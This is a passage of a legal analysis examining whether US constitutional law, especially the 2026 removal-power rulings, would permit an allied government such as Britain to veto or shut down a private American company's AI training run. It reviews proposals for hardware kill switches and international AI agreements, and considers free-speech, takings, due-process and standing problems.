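She relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court had upheld that law. The Court had described the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, and so outside the President's executive power. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), six justices overruled what remained of that decision and held that the President could dismiss her.

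Chief Justice Roberts explained that the commission's work is executive because it writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues them in federal court. When an agency carries out a command from Congress against private parties, he wrote, it uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The people who use that power act for the President, so the President must be able to dismiss them.

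Roberts based this partly on the drafting of the Constitution. Most state governors in the 1780s could act only with the consent of a council, but the drafters wanted one President whom voters could hold responsible. He also relied on a debate in 1789, when the first Congress created the earliest departments and concluded that the President could remove their heads without the Senate's approval.

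Thomas declined to join the parts of the opinion that limit its scope. Roberts noted that Congress can create bodies that have no executive power, and gave the Boy Scouts as an example. He contrasted the power to sue people with work "of an investigative and informative nature". He left open whether "functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch" might follow a different rule, and whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court.

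The opinions do not discuss treaties or joint commissions, so their implications for a foreign decision-maker must be inferred. The most natural inference weighs against giving Britain authority over the Texas company's training. An American official who decided under a federal statute whether the company could train its model would be using executive power as Roberts defined it. Congress could not protect that official from dismissal, even if the President had chosen the official and the Senate had agreed. It would be strange if Congress could give the same power to a British minister whom no President could dismiss.

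A defender of the veto would answer that the case is about the President's subordinates. Roberts reasoned that commissioners "exercise the President's power, not their own", while a British minister who withholds consent might be using only Britain's power to refuse. This is a respectable argument for a consent condition, because an act of Congress would impose the ban and American officials would enforce it. It does not justify letting Britain order a shutdown. Roberts wrote that the government's power to take companies to court "may not be cleaved off from the Executive Branch", and a power to close their data centers directly seems at least as executive.

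The passage about state councils could be used to challenge even a requirement of foreign consent. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning against a President who is "subject in whole or in part to the control and co-operation of others". If American officials had approved the Texas run but could not let it start without Britain's consent, the company's lawyers would compare Britain to one of those councils. The comparison is imperfect, because Congress could ban the run and the President would then have no power to allow it. A judge might still find it persuasive if Congress had left every important decision except the last to American officials.

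A President's agreement to Britain's veto probably would not make it constitutional, because later Presidents would inherit the veto without having chosen it. Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" the President with people he cannot work with, whereas a treaty needs the President's own agreement. But in a 2010 case about a board that oversees accountants, he had already rejected the idea that one President's approval can fix such a problem.

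The decision also affects how much weight courts will give to political practice. Justice Sotomayor noted in dissent that Congress had protected the members of independent agencies since 1887. Roberts replied that the Court had struck down the legislative veto in 1983 even though Congress had adopted nearly 300 such provisions over fifty years. He gave far more weight to what the first Congress did in 1789. This makes later practice less useful to supporters of an allied veto, including the long record of the trade panels, which began in 1988, and the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909.

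The Jay Treaty commissions are much older, and Roberts's exception for work traditionally done outside the executive branch might well cover them. None of those commissions had a veto over a private business, so the exception would be harder to extend to such a veto.

In 1790 Congress created a three-member commission to settle accounts between the federal government and the states after the Revolutionary War, and made its decisions final. Sotomayor treated it as an early example of a body independent of the President. Roberts answered that the President had appointed all three members and that nothing in the law stopped him from removing them. That answer doesn't work for the British members of the Jay Treaty commissions, whom the President neither appointed nor could remove. If Roberts's history is right, the best explanation of those commissions is that their members were settling disputes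 between countries, not carrying out American law. That explanation would be hard to apply to a minister ruling on the Texas run under an American statute.

Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress had given independent agencies broad power to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it thought the President would not control them, and the President now does. Congress would struggle to take that power back because the President can veto a repeal. Gorsuch therefore urged the Court to enforce the limits on delegation more strictly. An allied veto could be hard to repeal for the same reason. Congress might create one by a simple majority but later need two thirds of both houses to end it if the sitting President wanted to keep it.

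Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Jackson. She argued that the Constitution has no provision on removal other than impeachment, and that the 1789 debate settled only whether the Senate had to approve a dismissal. She wrote that more than a dozen Presidents had accepted independent agencies and that Congress had created dozens of them in reliance on the 1935 decision. She thought Congress and the President could judge better than the Court how to balance political control against expertise and stability.

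Her approach would leave more room for an allied veto, because it gives elected politicians more freedom to design new institutions. But she also stressed how much influence the President kept over the FTC. The President appointed its members, chose its chair, could affect its budget and could dismiss a commissioner for neglect or misconduct. A justice who agreed with her about the FTC could still object to a decision-maker over whom the President had none of these powers.

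### The Federal Reserve exception

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day, and Roberts wrote the majority opinion in both cases (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). In August 2025, President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, accusing her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. Her term runs until 2038, and the law lets a President dismiss a governor only "for cause".

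The Court held, 5–4, that this protection is constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The President must also give a governor notice and a hearing before removing them. The Court left in place an order that prevented Cook's dismissal, so she kept her job while her lawsuit continued, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Cook* (2026).

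The difference between the two cases is largely historical. The Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816. Both banks influenced the supply of money, and neither was fully under the President's control. Sotomayor noted in her *Slaughter* dissent that the First Bank's directors answered only to private stockholders, and that the President could remove just five of the Second Bank's twenty-five. She thought the majority had not explained why this history should protect only the central bank.

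*Cook* would be a weak precedent for an allied veto, though a defender could correctly cite the banks to show that early Congresses sometimes gave important economic power to people outside the President's control. The banks belonged to a particular tradition of keeping politicians away from the money supply, and there is no similar tradition of letting a foreign government decide what an American company may do at home. Federal Reserve governors also have much closer ties to the President than a British minister would. The President nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and the President can dismiss one for a good enough reason after a hearing.

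## Proposals for allied control of AI compute and the law they would meet, 2025 to 2026

Most people proposing foreign control over AI training work in AI safety research, and they have written far more about chips and voting rules than about the Constitution. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, which let someone shut chips down, and four require an authority's approval before training starts. The paper compares only whether the technology would work, not the legal or sovereignty problems, and it doesn't record who would control the switches or give the approval.

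Some plans leave that decision to national regulators. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) imagined each country's regulator approving training runs, so an American regulator would decide on the Texas run. An international agency would check that each country's rules were good enough, and countries that failed could not import advanced chips. Several later proposals give foreign governments more direct power.

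### Vetoes built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025) wrote *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. They describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and control what the chip may run. They suggest several ways to stop any country from getting far ahead in AI, including mutual vetoes. In the simplest version, each bloc of countries could disable much of the other blocs' compute by withholding operating licences. They also consider a narrower veto on new kinds of training runs that push the frontier, or on much larger deployments of existing models, but they think this would be harder to build.

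They don't expect governments to use the veto often. Its main purpose would be to let a country that is falling behind press the leader to slow down or share its technology. Britain might therefore refuse the Texas run, or threaten to, for reasons unrelated to its safety.

Small changes to the design determine who has a veto in practice. In one version, the chips need new rules every few months, and every approving country has to sign them. If the old rules expire first, the chips lock, so a single country could stop the whole industry by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie mostly treat this as a danger and suggest letting a majority of the approvers, or even one of them, extend the old rules. In an appendix, they also consider accepting it, on the grounds that everyone has a stake in AI development and so perhaps should have to consent to it.

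They also describe an operating licence that any one of several major states could sign, so chips would shut down only if all of those states refused. If the United States were one of them, it could always keep the Texas chips running by signing, and Britain would have no veto.

To guard against abuse of power, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow small computations, a guarantee they compare to a bill of rights, and that countries could write protections into their laws "or even constitutions". They don't ask whether the existing US Constitution would allow the veto.

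### A project with 52 percent American votes

In January 2026, the research organization Forethought proposed an international project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* models the project on Intelsat, the international organization that countries created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Forethought calls the plan work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

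The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Other countries and investors could hold the remaining shares, but companies would not get votes. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.

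Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include approving a training run, so the United States could apparently approve one alone.

The leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centers. If the United States voted for a large run at a project data center in Texas and the other eight founders voted against it, the United States would win the vote. But if the British prime minister could use the switch alone, the prime minister could still stop the run.

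Forethought does not say whether one member could do this. It explains the switches as protection against the United States seizing the data centers once the project has created AGI, which sounds more like an emergency power than a right to review every run. But it does not limit the switches to emergencies. Under its proposal, nobody could decrypt the project's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, unless two thirds of the founding members agreed. Forethought gives no such threshold for the switches, and its draft treaty omits them.

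That omission matters because the draft treaty also weakens the allies' other protection. It requires two thirds of the votes for a major decision but drops the separate requirement that two thirds of the founders agree. Outsiders, including companies, could buy 23 percent of the shares. If companies bought all of them, and only shares with voting rights counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 68 percent, and could make even major decisions alone. The kill switches might then be the allies' only real check, and each ally would have good reason to insist on the power to use one alone.

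A private company in Texas would worry more about the ban on outside training than about the switches, which would be in the project's own buildings. The draft treaty would still allow an outside training run above 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) if the project approved it and could check that the model would not learn to automate much of AI research. The United States could apparently use its votes to grant that approval over British objections. Forethought explains at length why the United States might want this bargain, but does not explain whether the Constitution would allow it to accept.

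### A Chinese inspector's signature

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, published a stricter proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty gives a foreign official a much clearer power over private AI training than the other two proposals do, although it is not an allied veto.

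Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, apart from special exemptions. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center, and "Either may withhold approval or require modifications." Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower limit in roughly a week. The Texas company's large run would therefore be illegal, and a Chinese inspector could block the medium-sized run it might try instead.

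A new technical body could also pause a run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities in the model. The United States and China could each veto that body's decisions, so Washington could apparently cancel a pause. The draft provides no similar way to override a Chinese inspector's refusal.

The treaty would permit remote switches in the chips, but the American and Chinese members of its governing council would have to agree to their use. In their notes, Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option they left out of the draft, which would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips to discourage withdrawal from the treaty.

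They touch on American constitutional law on property and speech. They suggest that Washington could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays, to gather chips into monitored buildings. They also note that courts have never settled whether secrecy rules for privately discovered nuclear information violate free speech. They cite treaties on nuclear tests, warships and missiles as precedents for the limits on training, but none of those treaties let a foreign official approve a private company's work.

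### What Washington can do by itself

A consent condition must be attached to an American ban or permit. As of December 2026, the federal government has a good deal of control over the release of AI models but much less over their training.

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

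That seems a fair description of how companies now release models, but it does not extend to training. Export law covers sending goods, software and technology abroad. Under a rule on "deemed exports", it also covers sharing controlled technology with foreign citizens inside the United States. The Commerce Department could perhaps use that rule to keep a company's foreign engineers away from a training run. It would have much more trouble using export law to stop American engineers from training a model that the company keeps in-house.

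The department could still influence training indirectly, because a company might not spend billions of dollars on a model it thinks it won't be able to sell. The strength of this pressure is hard to judge. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not explain how the June framework works.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, goes further into how companies run themselves. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. An auditor might well learn about a dangerous training run,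 but the accord is a voluntary promise, so a company could ignore the auditor without breaking the law.

The federal government would probably need a new statute to require permits. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) studied the legal risks of making companies get federal approval to train or release models, and concluded that Congress would have to act first because of the major questions doctrine and other limits on agencies. The 2026 tariff decision somewhat strengthens that conclusion.

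On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain is not currently asking for a veto, and a country could promise all of this and still make every decision about its own companies. Burnham also indicated that such principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so a British minister who had to rule on the Texas run would have no such law to apply.

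### Free speech

If Congress banned large training runs without British consent and Britain refused, the Texas company could argue that Britain cannot hold this power and also that the refusal violated the company's own rights. A treaty would not defeat the rights claims, because under *Reid v. Covert* international agreements cannot override constitutional rights.

The company might argue that training a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, since people read and discuss them, but not the weights, which only a machine can use. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1999), a case about encryption software. That overstates the ruling, which protected the readable source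 code and left object code undecided. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

The distinction is still sensible. A ban on the Texas run would stop the engineers from running their code on tens of thousands of chips, but would leave them free to write it, publish it and teach it to students.

The company would do better to base its argument on what people will say with the finished model. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that someone produces with an AI model as that person's speech. The government cannot avoid the First Amendment by regulating the equipment instead of the words. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A company could compare chips to paper and ink. But Minnesota's tax fell on a few large newspapers, while a limit on training would apply regardless of the model's purpose.

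If a court accepted this comparison, the permit would look like a licence to speak. Mark and Scher write that courts expect such a licence to come with clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a government that bears the burden of justifying a refusal. An American agency could meet these conditions, but a British minister who could refuse for any reason, at any time, without answering to an American court would meet none of them.

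Courts require less of a rule that is unrelated to the content of speech, and a limit on the amount of computation has a good chance of qualifying. But the Supreme Court said in 2002 that even under such a rule, officials who issue permits need adequate standards to guide them. Congress could supply them by counting a British refusal only if it arrives within 30 days and explains how the run fails a stated safety test. An American judge could then order the Commerce Department to disregard a refusal that failed either requirement. Britain would keep a veto, though a narrower one than it might want.

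Britain's reasons would matter too. If it refused because the model might criticize British policy, the ban would almost certainly fail in court. If it feared that the model would help terrorists make a biological weapon, the U.S. government could rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. Mark and Scher point out that the government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. But the justices deferred to Congress and the executive branch about a threat to American security, and they might not defer to a British ministry in the same way.

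### Property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". A company whose training run was stopped would still have its chips and could use them for other work, so its claim for compensation would probably depend on a balancing test from a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal. Judges consider how much money the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

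Owners of business equipment usually lose under this test. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) is a close precedent against the company. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close, hoping the miners would move to more useful mines. The owners kept their mines but could not operate them, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing. In a 1992 case about beachfront land, the Court said that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

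The takings claim would be stronger if Britain used a lock inside the chips. In 1982 the Court held that New York had taken property by making landlords accept small pieces of cable television equipment on their buildings, because a permanent physical occupation is a taking however little space it uses. The Texas company could compare that requirement to a law that forced it to put foreign-controlled locks in chips it already owned. A law requiring locks only in new chips would be easier for Congress to defend, since buyers would know about the locks before they bought the chips.

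Even if the company won, the usual remedy for a taking is money from the federal government, so it could be paid and still be unable to train its model. The government might also argue that Britain had stopped the chips. A federal appeals court accepted a similar defence in 1985, after El Salvador seized a coffee plantation during a land reform and the owner blamed American pressure. The court held that diplomatic persuasion did not make the United States responsible. That defence would be much weaker if Congress had required the locks and given Britain control of them.

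### Decisions by a commercial rival

The Fifth Amendment also guarantees due process, which normally includes notice and a fair hearing. Mark and Scher call due process concerns about an American approval system "negligible", but they advise regulators to define what a company is entitled to and when it becomes entitled to it. A foreign veto creates a problem they were not considering, because Britain may want its own AI companies to win.

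The best precedent is the long dispute over Amtrak's role in writing performance standards. Federal law gives Amtrak's trains priority over freight trains, although the freight railroads own most of the tracks. Under a 2008 statute, Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration had to write the standards together. If Amtrak's trains ran late too often, another federal agency could investigate and make a freight railroad pay damages for failing to give them priority. If Amtrak and the railroad agency could not agree on the standards, either could ask for an arbitrator to make a binding decision.

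The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight companies, sued. The D.C. Circuit decided in 2013 that Amtrak was a private company and could not share in writing federal rules. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court disagreed that Amtrak was private and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the remaining objections.

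The freight railroads won again in 2016, this time because Amtrak had a commercial interest. Congress had told it to operate as a for-profit business. The federal agency's role did not remove the conflict of interest, because the agency could not overrule Amtrak and a deadlock went to an arbitrator. The court also found that the method of appointing the arbitrator violated the Appointments Clause. An AI agreement that sent disputes between Washington and London to an arbitrator could have the same problem.

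In 2018 the D.C. Circuit removed only the arbitration provision from the statute. Amtrak could still help write the standards, but it could no longer force them on the agency. The agency still could not adopt them without Amtrak, so the company kept a kind of veto. Supporters of a consent condition could cite this as proof that an interested party may withhold consent. But a refusal by Amtrak, like a "no" vote by the tobacco growers in *Currin*, left other businesses free of new rules rather than under a ban.

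A British ministry does not sell AI models, so the company would have to show a less direct source of bias. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the Supreme Court considered an Ohio mayor who also judged traffic offences. The fines supplied a large part of the village's income, and the Court held that this denied defendants an impartial judge, even though the mayor did not keep the money himself. A British minister responsible for the growth of the country's AI industry is in a somewhat similar position.

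This argument can be overstated, because nearly every government wants its economy to grow, and courts usually presume that officials act honestly. The company would have a much stronger case if the minister refused the Texas run while a British rival was preparing a competing model. Aarne and Petrie's idea of using a veto to obtain technology would also make a refusal look self-interested. Britain could reduce the risk by giving the decision to a safety regulator with no responsibility for promoting British companies.

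Forethought's plan raises a more serious version of the Amtrak problem. The project would build AI for profit, pay its member governments a share, and also decide whether outside companies could train large models. The Texas company would have to ask a competitor for permission. Using American votes to make the decision would not entirely solve the problem, because the United States would be the project's largest shareholder.

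### Who could sue

Carol Anne Bond, who was convicted under a chemical weapons law, argued that Congress had invaded powers that belong to the states. A federal appeals court held that she could not raise this argument because she was not a state, but the Supreme Court ruled that she could. It later reversed her conviction, in 2014.

In *Bond v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held unanimously that someone who suffers a real injury from a law may argue that Congress had no power to pass it. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the division of power between the states and the federal government protects individual liberty as well as the states, and that the separation of powers within the federal government also protects individuals. The Texas company could rely on the separation of powers to argue that Congress had given an American official's job to a British one, even if the President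 approved of the arrangement.

The company would still need a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. A stopped run easily counts as an injury, and the company might not have to wait for a refusal before suing. In 2023 the Supreme Court let companies go straight to a federal trial court to argue that the agencies pursuing them had an unconstitutional structure, because going through an unlawful proceeding is itself a harm. An executive prosecuted for defying Britain could raise the same objections as a defence.

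A chip maker could probably challenge a rule forcing it to install foreign-controlled locks, and Texas could probably sue if Britain stopped a computing run at a state university, but a voter who simply dislikes foreign influence could not sue. Members of Congress usually can't sue over a loss of legislative power either. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that several members could not challenge a law that let the President cancel spending.

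The company would sue the Commerce Department rather than the foreign government, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments from most lawsuits in American courts. The Act has an exception for commercial activity, but refusing a permit is normally a government function. If the company won, a judge could order officials not to enforce the consent condition.

If Commerce enforced the veto through export controls, the company could not use the ordinary law that lets people challenge agency decisions as unreasonable, because Congress has exempted export controls from it. The company could still bring constitutional claims.

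A shutdown would be hardest to remedy once an operating licence had lapsed. A judge in Texas could declare the whole scheme unconstitutional, but neither that ruling nor a repeal by Congress would turn the chips back on. The company would do better to sue when the US government first required the locks. After a shutdown, it could ask for an order stopping American officials from punishing anyone who bypassed the locks, but it would still need engineers who knew how to bypass them.

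## Legal forms an allied veto could take

A lawyer who wanted to let Britain stop the Texas run would have to settle who approves the arrangement, who makes the final decision in American law, whether the President can overrule Britain, and what standard Britain must meet. Those choices largely determine what a court would do.

### Orders from foreign officials

The boldest form is a self-executing treaty under which a British official can order an American company to stop training. The President would sign it and two thirds of the senators present would approve it. The official would then make the final decision under whatever standard the treaty contained, and the President could not lawfully cancel an order while the treaty remained in force.

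Such a treaty might be valid even without the approval of the House of Representatives. When President Jimmy Carter agreed to hand the Panama Canal to Panama, sixty members of the House sued, arguing that giving away federal property required the approval of both houses. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the President in a 1978 opinion available on Justia.

The bigger problem is that a British official would be regulating an American company. According to the Department of Justice's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause*, the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that enforcement and regulatory powers could "be exercised only by 'Officers of the United States'". Even if the Appointments Clause does not cover foreign officials, a court would very probably strike down the power the treaty gives the British official after *Slaughter*.

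The CLOUD Act of 2018 comes close to this form. It lets approved foreign governments send orders for electronic evidence directly to American technology companies, and Britain has an agreement under it. The Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* explains that British investigators do not have to show an order to American officials first, and the order must satisfy British law rather than American law.

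The agreement with Britain only removes American rules that would have forbidden a company to hand over data in response to a British order. American law does not require the company to comply, so Britain has to enforce the order under its own law. Orders may not target Americans or people in the United States, and the US government can declare that the agreement does not apply in a particular case.

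Congress could remove any American rule that would prevent an AI company from obeying a British stop order. This law would be fairly safe from constitutional challenge because it would not require companies to obey. A company with offices and customers in Britain might comply for fear of British penalties, but the veto would be weak because a company that did no business there could ignore the order.

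### An American official who signs the order

Britain could instead send its objection to the Secretary of Commerce, who would issue the stop order. The Senate could approve the arrangement as a treaty, with a statute to carry it out, or both houses could approve it as a congressional-executive agreement.

Courts have shown little willingness to review whether an agreement should have been approved as a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) describes a lawsuit claiming that NAFTA was void because the Senate had not approved it as a treaty. A federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question, meaning one for Congress and the President to answer. Agreements outside the treaty process date back to at least 1792, when Congress authorized the Postmaster General to make agreements with foreign postmasters,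 according to The ALI Adviser, which published part of a 2026 draft restatement of American foreign relations law.

It matters much more whether the statute permits the Secretary to stop a run when Britain objects ("may") or requires it ("shall"). If the statute only permits this, an American official decides under a standard that Congress wrote. The President can direct the Secretary and dismiss one who refuses. A court would almost certainly uphold such a statute, but Britain would have only a right to be heard.

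If the Secretary must stop the run whenever Britain demands it, requiring the Secretary's signature gives the United States very little say in the decision. The President could dismiss a Secretary who obeyed Britain, but the next Secretary would have the same legal duty. The drug laws already require officials to act on some United Nations votes, but those officials can choose among several levels of control, whereas a Secretary who must sign a stop order has no choice. A court would probably treat Britain as the real decision-maker and strike the duty down.

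The 14-day rule from *Consumers' Research* offers a compromise between these two versions. A British objection would take effect unless the Secretary rejected it within that time, so it would stand whenever no US official was willing to sign a document declaring a run safe despite a close ally's objection. That could happen fairly often, though probably not for a run the White House cared about.

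### Consent as a condition of the licence

Congress could provide by ordinary legislation that a Commerce Department licence takes effect only if the allied government consents. Commerce could still refuse a licence on its own, and the President could not consent on the ally's behalf.

A court could uphold the condition or strike it down. *Siletz* and *Currin* support it, while *Slaughter* weighs against it. The condition still has a better chance of being upheld than any other form that leaves Britain with a real veto under American law.

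Drafters could improve that chance by treating Britain's silence as consent, so that Britain could stop the Texas run only by refusing, with an explanation, before a deadline. If silence counted as refusal, a British office could stop the run by ignoring the application, and an American judge would have no stated reasons to review.

### A joint commission

Suppose a treaty or statute creates an AI commission with three American and three British members and requires four votes for any decision. The effect of the four-vote rule depends on whether AI training is lawful before the commission votes.

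If the company needs the commission's approval, a tie leaves the run unlawful, so the three British members can block it by voting together, as the Canadian members can block a dam under the Boundary Waters Treaty. The President could dismiss the American members but not the British ones. This is essentially a consent condition. It has an older precedent, and the legal case for it would be stronger still if the commission had to follow published rules and give reasons, but the result in court would be uncertain.

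If the company may train unless the commission votes to stop it, a tie lets the training run go ahead. The British members then have no veto, because they need at least one American vote to stop a run. They still have more influence than advisers would, since they have to persuade only one American commissioner instead of the entire administration. But three British members and one American could outvote the other two Americans, and the company would object that foreign votes had produced a binding order against it. Also requiring a majority of the American members would remove most of that objection, but it would remove most of Britain's power too.

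Whichever rule Congress chose, the American members would probably need Senate confirmation under *Arthrex*.

### Foreign nominees on an American board

The United States has also put people proposed by a foreign government on the board of a federal agency. Under the *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977*, the agency, called the Panama Canal Commission, ran the canal until the end of 1999. Its board had five Americans and four Panamanians proposed by Panama. From 1990, its chief administrator was also a Panamanian proposed by Panama.

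Under the U.S. Code, the President appointed all nine members and could dismiss them at will, and each member took an oath to carry out the job faithfully. The statute required Senate confirmation only for the American members. The treaty obliged the United States to remove a Panamanian member if Panama asked. To remove one on its own initiative, the United States had to consult Panama first to try to reach agreement, and Panama would propose the replacement.

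Panama could not win a board vote if the American members voted together, and the statute required them to vote as a Defense Department officer on the board directed. The board could do business only when Americans made up a majority of those present, so the Panamanian members could not pass anything while their American colleagues were away. Carter (1979), in *Panama Canal Act of 1979 Statement on Signing H.R. 111 Into Law*, accurately said that Panama would have "a minority voice". The treaty's separate joint committees on canal policy and the environment could only make recommendations.

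Congress could set up a similar board in the Commerce Department to license training runs and let Britain propose some of its members. The Constitution sets citizenship rules for the President and members of Congress but not for other officials, so a British citizen could be an officer of the United States. If the nominee kept a British government job or salary, Congress would have to consent, because the Constitution forbids American officials to accept a foreign office or payment without Congress's permission. The Senate should also confirm the British members if their decisions would be final. The appointment of the Panamanian members without confirmation is weak evidence that confirmation is unnecessary, since the President exercised his authority over their agency through the Secretary of Defense.

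A court would probably uphold a board like this, because the President would appoint all its members and could dismiss any of them, and they would be applying an American statute. For the same reasons, the board would give Britain inside information and a chance to argue, but no veto.

Congress might try to create an allied veto by requiring at least one British board member to approve every licence. The President could respond by dismissing British members until Britain proposed someone more agreeable. If the law required Britain's permission for a dismissal, it would conflict directly with *Slaughter*. The canal board is also a limited precedent because it managed a federal operation on Panama's territory and did not decide whether private companies inside the United States could use their own equipment.

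### Promises the President can make alone

A President could sign a sole executive agreement giving Britain a veto without waiting for Congress. American courts would still let the President overrule a British refusal, because the agreement could not create a licensing system that Congress had never enacted.

In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a U.S. executive agreement with Canada meant to keep imported seed potatoes from being sold as food. The court reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the court also relied on the government's failure to follow a procedure in an existing statute, so its broader constitutional statement may not bind later judges. The ruling would still cause difficulty for an administration trying to regulate training runs by executive agreement.

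A non-binding pledge is much safer. In a 1974 case, foreign steel producers had negotiated with American officials and promised to limit their exports to the United States. The D.C. Circuit upheld the arrangement because nobody could enforce the promises. A dissenting judge thought enforceability was beside the point, since governments make such bargains to change behavior and usually succeed. In AI, likewise, a public promise by the President to take British objections seriously might well influence Commerce, even though Britain could not sue if he broke it.

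The executive branch already uses non-binding texts for some AI matters, including a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a 2022 amendment requires the Secretary of State to send significant ones to Congress, with an account of the legal authority behind them. One sign of significance is an effect on the rights or responsibilities of people in the United States, so a pledge about private training runs would probably qualify. Pledges made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt, so an administration could avoid this reporting requirement if it treated large training runs as a military matter.

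If the company sued over the pledge alone, a judge would probably find nothing to strike down. If Commerce tried to stop the run because of the pledge, the company would ask which statute allowed that, and Commerce could not cite the pledge as its legal authority.

### A private promise to Britain

The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so the Texas company could give Britain a veto by contract even if Congress could not impose one. The contract would set the standard for the veto, and no American official would have to approve it. The company could break the contract and pay damages, but a judge might order it to comply if money would not make up for the breach.

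An agreement giving an ally a veto over a company's activity works only if the company is free to refuse. The Supreme Court said in 1982 that the government is responsible for a private decision if it has used "coercive power" or given the decision "significant encouragement". A company that signed under that kind of pressure could raise the same constitutional objections as a company bound by statute.

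Private conduct can count as government action when the government encourages it without ordering it. Federal rules once allowed railroads to test workers for drugs and alcohol after certain accidents and safety violations, but did not require the tests. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated the tests as government searches because the rules overrode conflicting laws and union contracts, forbade the railroads to bargain away their power to test, and gave the government access to some results. The Court also found the searches reasonable, so a finding of government action does not always decide the case.

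Threats are easier to classify. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a New York regulator could not use threats of enforcement to make insurers cut ties with a gun-rights group because of its speech. If Commerce told the Texas company that it would have trouble getting export licences unless it signed with Britain, the contract would look much more like federal regulation than a business decision. If Commerce only said that it welcomed such contracts, the company's choice would probably still count as private.

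Many cases would fall between these two. After Commerce's action against Anthropic in June 2026, a company might reasonably take a polite request from the department as a warning. Its lawyers would still need evidence that it acted under duress, because judges do not assume this of every company that does business with the government.

### How American rules treat a foreign veto

Even a freely signed contract could cause problems, because American law already treats some foreign vetoes over American companies as a security risk. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews deals that give foreigners control of American businesses. The President can block a deal or order a foreign owner to sell.

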